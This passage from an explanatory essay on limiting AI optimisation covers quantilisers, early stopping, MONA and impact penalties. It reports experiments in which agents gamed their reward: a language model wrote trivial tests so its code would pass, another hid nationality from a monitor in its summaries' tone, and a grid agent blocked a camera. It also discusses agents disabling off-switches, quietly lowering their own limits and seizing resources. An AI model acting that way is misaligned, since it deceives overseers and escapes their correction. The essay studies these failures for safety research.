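| Shallower search | How many steps ahead the agent works out consequences | The agent's estimate of everything after that point |
| Early stopping | How many plans the agent examines, or how long its training lasts | How much progress each step makes |
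| Shorter horizon | Which future results count towards the agent's choice | Anything the agent can achieve within the horizon |

Searching less deeply is different from having a shorter horizon. A chess program that searches three moves ahead still has the goal of winning the game, so it has to estimate how good each position is after those three moves. It then plays towards the position with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. A program with a three-move horizon would give no weight to anything after the third move, so it would not need such an estimate.

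Early stopping works well only if the search is inefficient. An agent that examines 1,000 plans drawn at random from the pink-car reference probably won't see plan E. But an agent that can discard the lower-scoring half of the remaining plans at every step needs only 20 steps to narrow a million plans down to one. A limit of 1,000 steps therefore restricts the first agent but not the second, and a better algorithm can turn the first into the second.

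A softer version penalises the agent for the time it takes. *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on LessWrong, includes a 2019 proposal by Linda Linsefors to regularise optimisation this way. If the penalty applies to thinking time, a sensible agent stops searching when it expects the penalty for another minute to exceed the gain in score. This discourages it from searching for tiny improvements such as plan E's, but it will keep searching if it expects a large gain, even one that comes only from an error in the score.

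### Does more search at run time make things worse?

Recent experiments with language models test the cap on candidates most directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured the accuracy of best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With standard reward models, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n, the number of candidates, grew. The paper assumes that reward models overrate some answers unlike those they were trained on.

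A cap on n avoids the decline but also gives up any benefit a larger sample could have offered. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) asks whether a better selection rule could keep answers improving as computation increases, and *From Curiosity to Caution* also looks for such a rule. This would reduce the need for a cap to guard against this kind of error.

The search can also choose among unfinished solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a method called beam search, which works like this:

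1. The language model writes several candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. A verifier, which is another trained model, scores each partial solution.
3. The search keeps the best few and discards the rest.
4. The language model continues the ones it kept, and the process repeats until they are finished.

They used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of verifier. One kind estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions without a verifier. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

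With a single finished solution, beam search did much better. On GSM8K, with the step-judging verifier, it led by over 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH, a harder set of problems, beam search with the other verifier fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points worse at 32.

Yu and colleagues then examined the failed searches that used the answer-predicting verifier. In 77% to 89% of them, depending on the model and the problems, the language model had found at least one path that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier had discarded every such path. Beam search with this verifier also fell further behind repeated sampling on harder problems. With 32 solutions, it was 3.1 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 23.9 points behind on the hardest. If the models had not trained on the hardest level,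 the gap was 32.8 points. So the verifier was least reliable on hard and unfamiliar problems, where designers most want to use search.

These results are weaker evidence of exploitation than the GSM8K decline. Beam search still solved more problems as the number of finished solutions grew, though it improved more slowly than repeated sampling. The comparison also favours repeated sampling, because it assumes that someone can recognise the one right answer among 32. But when Yu and colleagues kept the number of paths fixed and gave the verifier more candidates to choose from, the results did not improve and sometimes got worse, so a cap on candidates would have done little harm there.

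### MONA: a horizon limit in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a limit on the horizon in *MONA* (2025). They wanted a method that would still help when people can't tell that an agent is misbehaving. They doubt that early stopping, KL penalties or quantilisers will be enough, because an agent's distance from its starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous its actions are or how hard they are to supervise.

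The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term, so that the agent maximises

reward now + overseer's approval

where the approval is a person's or another model's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward three steps later, because that later reward doesn't affect the training of the current action.

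This addresses what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. They built three small environments where this could happen. In the first two, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps.

In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. With MONA, the agent earned less reward in training but did much better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They told the model at the start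 that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

In the second task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For applicants with identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low and warned that an English applicant had little money to spare. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions became much less accurate. The MONA agent's accuracy didn't change, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

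Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary training, the reward for the final decision also influenced how the agent learned to write the summary. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent given ordinary training still left it out. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

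The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in and score twice. The researchers varied the agent's horizon. With good approval, a one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, one-step agents were less reliable and a somewhat longer horizon was needed, but a range of horizons still gave good results without cheating.

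*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of this game. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

However, that agent's approval came from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the overseer with classifiers trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough either to cheat or to do the task well. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

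The approval must also not depend on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the frozen copy to make more accurate decisions.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The lower reward is acceptable when the score is misleading, as it was in the programming task, but in Go the score is exactly right and MONA would make the program weaker.

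MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval for each action is the total reward an expert would earn after it, the agent picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. That action is at least as good as the expert's own choice, and choosing this way at every step can't bring the total reward below the expert's. Farquhar and colleagues prove this only for the measured reward, so the result doesn't rule out hidden harm.

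There is no proof that a short horizon prevents long-term cheating. An agent might take the first step of a trick because that step looks good by itself, and then be close enough to the reward to finish it. Longer horizons don't always earn more, either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The researchers think that stumbling on a harmful trick is much less likely than finding one by planning for it. That seems reasonable, although it depends on how common such tricks are. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so a model that had picked up long-term aims elsewhere could still pursue them.

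The larger gap is that MONA does not stop an agent from gaming its evaluator within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers, and a chatbot can still flatter its user in one reply, because the agent is still trying to get the highest rating for its next action. The argument against optimising an evaluator therefore applies again, on a smaller scale. The overseer can check every option if the agent is choosing among ten buttons. But if the agent is writing a hundred words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible messages, and some of them may well mislead the overseer.

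Designers can make the steps shorter, so that each one is easy to judge and can't do serious damage. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They warned that the steps might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman agent, and they didn't know how short.

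## How limiting search differs from limiting side effects

The methods so far make extreme plans less likely by limiting how the agent chooses, without measuring what a plan does to the world. An impact measure is a formula for how much a plan changes the world beyond its task. Designers subtract the result from the proxy objective. An agent with a good impact measure wouldn't seize resources to guard a pink car, because that would change many other things.

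Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an early version. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the task score, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so the agent can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well. The baseline for comparison is the world in which the AI never came on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

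Any action moves some atoms, so the worlds with and without the AI are never identical. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing them through millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact measure R is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They want to count only predictable effects. If the AI serves an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to tip a close election, its impact still counts as low.

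### Keeping other states within reach

Later researchers turned the idea into penalties that they could test. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = highest achievable average of γ^(number of steps from x to y)

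where γ is 1 or slightly less. A state the agent can never reach counts as 0. The impact is then

average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

and the agent loses β times this amount from its reward at each step.

For example, suppose a car can be grey, pink, dented or scrapped, and any change takes one step, except that a scrapped car stays scrapped. With γ = 0.99 and a grey car as the baseline, painting the car pink makes grey slightly harder to reach, so the impact is 0.0025. Scrapping it puts three of the four states out of reach, so the impact is 0.745. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, would penalise scrapping one car as much as scrapping a hundred.

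The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds:

- The starting state. In a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In several versions, it then put the vase back, because a broken vase matched the baseline.
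- The state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This "stepwise inaction" baseline avoided both problems.

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in both of these worlds and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. The researchers chose β using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. Real designers wouldn't have this measure, so the results show what the penalty can do when someone has found a good weight.

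### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task and may be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could still do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a. Then

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

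scale = Σ Qᵢ(do nothing)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so this is also a stepwise baseline.

Suppose a car-painting agent that does nothing could then attain 4, 6 and 10 on three auxiliary goals. Hiring a body shop changes these to 4, 5 and 10, because the agent has less money. The changes total 1, and dividing by the scale of 20 gives a penalty of 0.05. Seizing resources changes the values to 14, 16 and 20, so the changes total 30 and the penalty is 1.5. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the agent loses about 0.03 for hiring the body shop and about 1 for seizing resources, which equals the reward for a pink car.

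A measure that counted only decreases in what an agent can attain would not penalise seizing resources. Counting increases also helps penalise an agent for disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off can attain almost nothing if it does nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also discourage useful changes.

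Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with 30 random goals got the best outcome in all five. An ordinary Q-learner failed the first three. The version of relative reachability they tested, which used the "never acted" baseline and counted only decreases, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass if it used their baseline and counted increases as well as decreases, so the results are stronger evidence for these design choices than for AUP itself. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test.

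### Changing the score or changing the search

An impact measure changes what the agent scores, while a limit on optimisation changes how hard the agent pursues whatever score it has. We can combine them or use either alone:

- Impact penalty only: take the plan with the highest value of score − λ × impact.
- Quantiliser only: quantilise, ranking the plans by score.
- Both: quantilise, ranking the plans by score − λ × impact.

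The first agent is still a maximiser, although it ranks the plans differently.

Designers subtract both KL penalties and impact measures from the agent's score. A KL penalty depends on how likely the agent is to choose a plan compared with the reference, while an impact measure depends on what the plan does. An agent that favours a harmless enamel the reference rarely chooses gets a large KL penalty and hardly any impact penalty. If the reference often burns down garages, an agent that does so equally often gets no KL penalty for it but a large impact penalty.

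We can compare the limits by giving the pink-car task to four agents. As before, each unit of hidden cost cancels a thousandth of a pink car. The impact penalty is also a thousandth of the measured impact, and the quantilisers use q = 0.1. In the first case, every plan's measured impact equals its hidden cost.

The second case also includes a plan F, which paints the car and then takes control of everything nearby to keep it as it would otherwise have been. F has a score of 0.9999, a hidden cost of a million and a reference probability of one in a billion. The impact measure wrongly assigns F an impact of zero.

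In the third case, the measure is accurate and there is no plan F, but half the body shops use a paint that copies itself onto everything it touches, at a hidden cost of a million. The table gives each agent's expected true value.

| Agent | Accurate measure | One rare plan fools the measure | A common plan is disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit | −999 | −999 | −999 |
| Impact penalty only | 0.989 | −999 | 0.989 |
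| Quantiliser only | 0.959 | 0.959 | −494 |
| Both | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.935 |

With an accurate measure of side effects, the agent that maximises the penalised score does best. It repaints the car repeatedly and locks it away, which scores well enough to outweigh the modest hidden harm. An agent that also quantilises does 0.02 worse, because it usually chooses a body shop instead.

In the second case, the penalised maximiser always takes plan F, while the agent with both limits takes it at most once in 100 million. In the third case, about half the time, the plain quantiliser picks a body shop that uses the self-copying paint, because such shops are common in the reference and score as well as any other. The penalty moves them to the bottom of the ranking.

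Only the agent with both limits avoids disaster in all three cases. It would still fail if a common plan were disastrous but had a low measured impact. For example, if the self-copying paint had a measured impact of zero, this agent would also use it about half the time.

### Driving measured impact to zero

Agents that try very hard to reduce a flawed measure have a general reason to choose plans like Plan F, though it may look contrived. Arbital's page *low impact* considers an AI that has to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. The AI might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they act as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. If the measure counts any movement of the air, the AI might set up weather control so that its later actions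 disturb the weather less.

An agent that cares only about minimising its impact can do nothing, which has zero impact by definition, so it has no need for galaxies or weather control. But an agent that also has to cure cancer can't get the reward by doing nothing, and once it has cured someone, the world differs from the baseline. It then has a reason to cancel out as much of the difference as it can.

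The stepwise baseline removes some of this incentive because the agent starts afresh from the current state of the world after each action, but it has other flaws. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. The agent could also build the weather control into the job, for instance by using paint that contains the necessary machines, to reduce the measured impact of its later actions.

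Other measures of side effects fail because they stop distinguishing between actions. If every action eventually changes all the weather, every action may get the maximum penalty, and the penalty then gives the agent no reason to avoid causing a hurricane where it wants one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest counting only predictable effects, which avoids this problem, but *low impact* raises the possibility that the agent could then release a poison as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt.

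A milder optimiser gets the measured impact fairly low and then stops, without searching through strange plans for a tiny further reduction. The impact measure therefore has to be accurate only for most of the plans the agent is likely to consider, not for every possible plan.

### Easy plans with huge effects

Mildness alone doesn't make an agent careful. It might take the first easy plan it finds, and for an agent with powerful tools, that plan could be to release self-copying paint. Arbital makes the same distinction using a broomstick that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Flooding the workshop is excess effort, which mild optimisation should prevent. But the broomstick could also fill the cauldron neatly and then destroy the world after one o'clock, when its task is over. Preventing this excess impact requires a separate penalty.

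The case for limiting both search and side effects is that each limit covers the other's usual failure. A small, achievable goal also helps, but isn't enough by itself. Combining the limits is also sensible engineering, because designers should try to make each part safe on its own and still assume it has a flaw.

Some researchers would nevertheless put most of their effort into mild optimisation. An impact penalty is another proxy, and adding one that is slightly wrong can make a maximiser worse. An agent that would otherwise have painted a car and stopped might now try to control the weather. Mild optimisation addresses the underlying problem, which is optimisation pressure, by reducing it on every proxy at once. Its usual failure is negligence, which these researchers consider easier to deal with than an agent searching for loopholes. This seems right when the reference consists of ordinary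 human plans, because people have already removed most of the easy disasters, but it is much less convincing for a satisficer with no trusted reference.

The impact penalty has an advantage over mildness when an agent builds a successor. The penalty is part of the agent's goal and covers the successor's effects too, so the agent has a reason to give the successor the same penalty. A satisficer has no similar reason to build another satisficer. Armstrong and Levinstein are less confident about this advantage, because their agent calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates and might change how it makes them. They also expect goals that aren't ordinary utility functions to be unstable when an agent can modify itself.

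### Adjusting the limits

Designers of both kinds of agent have to choose a number, λ or q. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure and thought it unsafe, because a million small reductions might leave the agent doing nothing and the next might take it straight past the safe range.

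The pink-car case has such a jump, but only at a very small weight on impact. If impact is measured accurately, the penalised maximiser chooses the lock-up plan at weights from about 0.003 down to one in a billion. Just below that, it switches to seizing resources, and its hidden cost jumps from 10 to a million. The safe range is this wide only because seizing resources adds so little to the score. A quantiliser's guarantee has no comparable jump, because halving q doubles the limit on expected hidden cost.

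*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty and adjusts its weight as failures occur, but the agent still takes the action with the highest penalised score.

### Where the two approaches overlap

In practice a quantiliser often limits side effects as well. If the reference describes what people ordinarily do, and people rarely do things with enormous effects, a 0.1-quantiliser can do them at most ten times as often as people do. Krakovna and colleagues agree that quantilising helps to prevent side effects, but note that it doesn't provide a way to quantify them. An impact measure could identify which part of a plan has a large effect, which a quantiliser can't do. *Low impact* suggests using such a measure to sort a plan's effects by size and show people the largest, even if the measure isn't reliable enough to guide the agent.

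MIRI also mentions "targeted-impact" quantilising, in which the agent has a low impact within a restricted domain but not overall. This could let designers gain more from optimising without a proportional increase in harm, if they know where the dangerous effects would be.

Designers could also combine the approaches by building the reference from an impact measure, giving less probability to actions with larger AUP penalties. They would then need no model of human behaviour. But most low-impact actions accomplish nothing, so this reference has the same drawback as a uniform one. It would also give too much probability to any harmful action whose penalty was too small.

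Armstrong and Levinstein start from a penalty on side effects and arrive at something close to a quantiliser. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw makes the recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, people announce whether the recommended stock did best. The penalty compares the worlds with the AI on and off only where the announcement is yes, so the AI can raise the chance of success above one in a thousand without being penalised for the success itself. The random draw could have given the same advice, so the advice corresponds to at most about ten bits of optimisation pressure. Unlike a quantiliser, the AI is also penalised for any other difference it makes to the world.

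### Good outcomes that are unlikely by default

Both approaches can prevent good outcomes along with bad ones. The quantiliser's cap also limits the chance of choosing unlikely plans that everyone would welcome, and an impact measure penalises any important success. If an AI cured cancer, patients would notice, hospitals would lose income and the population would grow, and all of this would count as impact.

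Designers could exempt every consequence of completing the task from an impact measure, but that would also exempt self-copying machines in the paint. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would require designers to say which ones those are, and impact measures were supposed to make that unnecessary.

A single low-impact AI wouldn't help to deflect an asteroid heading towards Earth, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs to aim a laser at it. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob calculates the vertical one. Each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little effect, and each AI gives it. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

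This works only if neither AI can see that the other is on. If they were robots walking around the same room, each would have to explain away the other's presence, and their behaviour would become unpredictable.

An impact measure can also fail to count dangerous changes when two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each could then measure its own impact as close to zero, however much the two changed together, because the other would have done the same things anyway. An agent might even build its own backup to lower its measured impact in this way.

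## Whether the limits hold when search is very capable

A quantiliser that paints cars needs only a modest q, because good paint jobs are common. Critics of mild optimisation worry more about agents that search far more widely than people can and work on problems that nobody has solved. Their case has four premises:

1. The plans people most want from such an agent are extremely rare under any reference distribution they trust.
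2. An agent can reliably choose plans that rare only if its limit is too loose to guarantee safety.
3. Many of the plans that would achieve such feats are harmful, so the danger isn't just theoretical.
4. Even a strict limit may not last, because the agent has no particular reason to keep it and its developers have reasons to loosen it.

### How rare the most useful plans are

Nobody has cured Alzheimer's disease, so a distribution that describes what people do gives very little probability to a plan that would cure it. The same is true of another use Taylor had in mind, an organisation using an AI to shut down rogue AI projects. She left open whether a quantiliser would be capable enough for this.

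One reply is that the rarity of good plans depends on how much work each plan covers. An afternoon's work by one biologist almost never produces a cure, but a twenty-year programme of ten thousand biologists might well produce one. If each plan is a whole research programme, good plans may not be rare. But designers would then need a trustworthy reference for plans of that size. They can record many afternoons in laboratories but very few twenty-year programmes, so most of the details in a model of whole programmes would be guesswork. The premise therefore seems right for plans short enough that designers can check the reference, and less certain for longer ones.

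### What a loose limit guarantees

Suppose a plan drawn from the reference distribution does the job with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability c. A quantiliser's chance of success is at most s/q, so it needs a q close to s to succeed reliably. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most c/q, which is about c/s when q is close to s.

The average error in the score has a similar limit. Demski and Garrabrant suggest choosing an acceptable risk first and calculating the top fraction, q, from it. For catastrophes, if c is one in a billion and the designers accept a risk of one in a million, q must be at least one in a thousand.

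The table keeps c at one in a billion and sets q equal to s. The second column gives the guarantee, and the last two give the actual chance of catastrophe under different assumptions about how the catastrophic plans score.

| Frequency of useful plans, s | Highest possible chance of catastrophe | Chance if 1% of catastrophic plans score in the top fraction s | Chance if catastrophic plans score like any others |
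|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | No guarantee (c/s = 10) | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |

In the last row, the agent might cause a catastrophe every time, or almost never. The formula describes the worst case, in which catastrophic plans outscore all others, and doesn't estimate what will happen.

The ratio c/s is the number of catastrophes people would cause for each success if they kept trying in their ordinary way. The guarantee disappears when the ratio reaches one. This is somewhat reassuring about medicine, because it is hard to believe that medical researchers would cause ten catastrophes for every disease they cured. Designers could lower the ratio by using a reference made up of careful specialists, who succeed more often than other people without being much more dangerous.

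But a quantiliser usually draws from a model of people, and c has to include the model's mistakes. To be 95% confident that the model's rate of catastrophe is below one in a billion, someone would have to examine about three billion samples without finding a catastrophe. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator can also give some probability to things people would never do. When s is 10⁻¹⁰, even a tiny error of this kind may outweigh the useful plans.

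Demski and Garrabrant also warn that the acceptable risk is adjustable, and that raising it seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose the catastrophic plans all have the highest scores and c is one in a billion. With q at one in a million, the agent causes a catastrophe once in a thousand runs on average, so a hundred trial runs would probably pass without one. Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the probability of catastrophe by at most ten, but three such reductions would make it certain.

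### Whether successful plans are usually harmful

How close the agent comes to this worst case depends on how often the highest-scoring plans are harmful. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argued that successful plans for very hard tasks are nearly always harmful. He imagines drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that can be written in some existing formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

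He reasons that such a task usually requires a lot of knowledge, and that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes gathering resources and removing possible threats. These steps help with almost any difficult goal. On this view the danger comes from the task itself, so an agent can be dangerous without hostile aims or self-awareness.

The argument is directly relevant to quantilisers, because an agent with a very small q picks plans almost entirely for their success. But Bensinger's plans come from a distribution over formal text, whereas a quantiliser's come from its reference distribution. Suppose that under a human reference, one plan in 10¹⁰ emulates a brain harmlessly and one in 10¹³ does so by seizing the world's resources. A quantiliser with q at 10⁻¹⁰ would seize resources at most about once in a thousand runs. If the reference consisted of random programs, the two frequencies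 might be reversed, and the agent would then nearly always seize resources.

Readers of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on LessWrong raised similar objections. Quintin Pope pointed out that human plans don't look random, and took this as evidence that learned planners needn't produce random-looking plans either. He added that we can describe any way of generating plans as random sampling from some distribution, so the argument needs a claim about which distribution an AI will use. Another reader doubted that most successful plans would be lethal, even among short ones.

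A defender of the argument suggested restating it to say that human plans come from a distribution shaped by biology and culture, and that large neural networks lack this background, so their plans will differ from ours much more than people's plans differ from each other's. Pope had already pointed out that training on human writing gives networks at least some human-like tendencies. The defender accepted this, but thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expects things to go well. Pope's point seems right for a model that only continues human text, but it is weaker evidence about a model that developers have then trained heavily to get results.

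A related objection is that maximising isn't the main problem, because an agent with a modest goal may still come into conflict with people. If it wants only a few trillion paperclips, people who find out may try to switch it off, and the surest way to get the paperclips may be to prevent them from doing so. This is a good reason not to rely on a modest goal. It is less of a problem for a quantiliser, which doesn't have to choose the surest plan and rarely will if people hardly ever choose it. But if nearly every plan that reaches the goal involves such a conflict, a quantiliser will come into conflict with people too.

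### Whether a quantiliser stays a quantiliser

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilisers are reflectively stable, because a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

Taylor replies that building a maximiser is rare under the reference distribution, so a quantiliser will rarely build one. This makes a quantiliser safer than a satisficer, which may accept such a plan because it passes the threshold. But a quantiliser can be unlikely to drop its limit at any one moment and still have no reason to protect it.

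Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current utility function. Such a maximiser has a reason to keep its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do worse by its present standards. This doesn't protect a quantiliser's q, because the score doesn't depend on q and a successor with a smaller q usually looks better by the agent's present standards.

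A small chance per decision can also become a large one over time. Suppose the plan "lower my own q" comes up in the reference once in a million decisions and always scores in the top tenth. A 0.1-quantiliser then takes it once in 100,000 decisions. At a thousand decisions a day, the chance that it has lowered q at least once is 63% after 100 days and 95% after 300. The new setting then stays in place unless someone notices.

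Handing the work to an optimiser may not be rare. People already use route planners, advertising systems and machine-learning programs that search for the highest score. If one in ten ordinary software plans involves training a model to maximise some measure, and those plans score best, a 0.1-quantiliser will always choose one. Most such models are harmless, but an agent that knows how to build much more capable ones could cause harm by following the same ordinary practice.

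The limit can also weaken gradually. Suppose each agent builds a successor that uses the previous agent's behaviour as its reference and quantilises at 0.1. The first agent can make a plan at most ten times as likely as under the original reference, the second a hundred times, and so on. By the ninth agent, a one-in-a-billion plan can be certain, although every agent kept to its own tenfold limit.

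Designers could count whatever optimisation a successor does against the first agent's limit. Building a maximiser would then use up the whole allowance, even if the agent needed only one line of code to do it. This would require a reference distribution over what happens in the world rather than over the agent's actions. But good results such as a cure are also very unlikely under that distribution, which makes the first premise less plausible.

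A simpler remedy is to keep the limit outside the agent's control, in a program that draws plans, scores them and picks one at random from the best fraction q. People could check that program regularly and restore its settings. This prevents the agent from changing q as long as it can't tamper with the program or persuade the people who run it. A chosen plan could still include building a new agent without the limit.

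### Why developers might loosen the limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that constraining an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. This gives developers a reason to loosen the constraint, especially when they compete.

In the pink-car example, a firm that lowers q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises its score from 0.970 to 0.999. Its customers notice that more cars come out pink. The expected hidden harm rises about 90-fold, but if most of it falls on other people, the firm loses little.

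Firms are most tempted to loosen the limit when ordinary plans almost never solve the problem, which is also when the guarantee is weakest. The firm with the loosest limit may then be the only one with a product to sell. The temptation is weaker here because ordinary plans already work well. A firm gains only three percentage points, and a single visible disaster could cost it far more in lost business.

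A regulator could impose the same q on everyone, but it would also have to control the reference. Otherwise a firm could train its model on the best tenth of the model's own outputs, do this six times in total, and call the result its reference. It would comply with a limit of q = 0.1 while drawing from roughly the top ten-millionth of the original distribution.

### Splitting a hard task into ordinary steps

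The main way to avoid a tiny q is to divide the task into steps that people often do well. This is how people have solved most hard problems. Even an unprecedented drug comes largely from reading papers, choosing compounds and repeating experiments.

Suppose a cure takes five independent steps, and people get each one right once in a hundred attempts. They would complete the whole sequence once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilises whole sequences therefore needs a q of about 10⁻¹⁰, while an agent that quantilises each step separately needs a q of only 0.01 at each step. If the reference causes a catastrophe at any given step once in a billion attempts, the risk from quantilising each step is at most one in ten million per step, or one in two million for all five.

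The limits multiply over the steps, so the agent has still made the successful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. The better figure, which looks like a huge improvement on having no guarantee, depends on the added assumption that any catastrophe comes from one step by itself. That assumption could fail if, for instance, one step developed a paint that copies itself to repair scratches, and a later step removed an expensive ingredient that keeps the paint from spreading to other surfaces. People might reasonably approve either change without seeing the danger of making both.

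Splitting the task lets people check the intermediate results. They can ask what each step is for, test the paint in a sealed room and stop the project if something seems odd. This is probably the best reason to expect a series of ordinary steps to be safer than one extraordinary plan, but the protection comes as much from these checks as from the quantiliser. A long project also needs many checks. With the same risk per step and q at 0.1, a million steps could carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, even if combining the steps adds no further danger.

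Someone also has to know how to divide the task. If an agent compares a million ways of dividing it and keeps the one it predicts will work best, that choice adds about 20 bits of optimisation pressure before the first step. The division could then cause harm even though every individual step looks normal.

An agent could instead become more capable by working faster, without selecting harder. A twenty-year programme with ten thousand researchers takes 200,000 researcher-years. A million copies of an imitator, each working at ten times human speed, could do that much thinking in about a week, even with q set to 1. Physical work would take longer, since, as a reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* remarked, no amount of intelligence shortens an hour-long centrifuge run. The designers would also have to trust the imitators in an organisation unlike any in the human records. Still,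 this is a strong reply to the claim that an agent needs a tiny q to do anything people can't, at least for things people would eventually achieve.

### When a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

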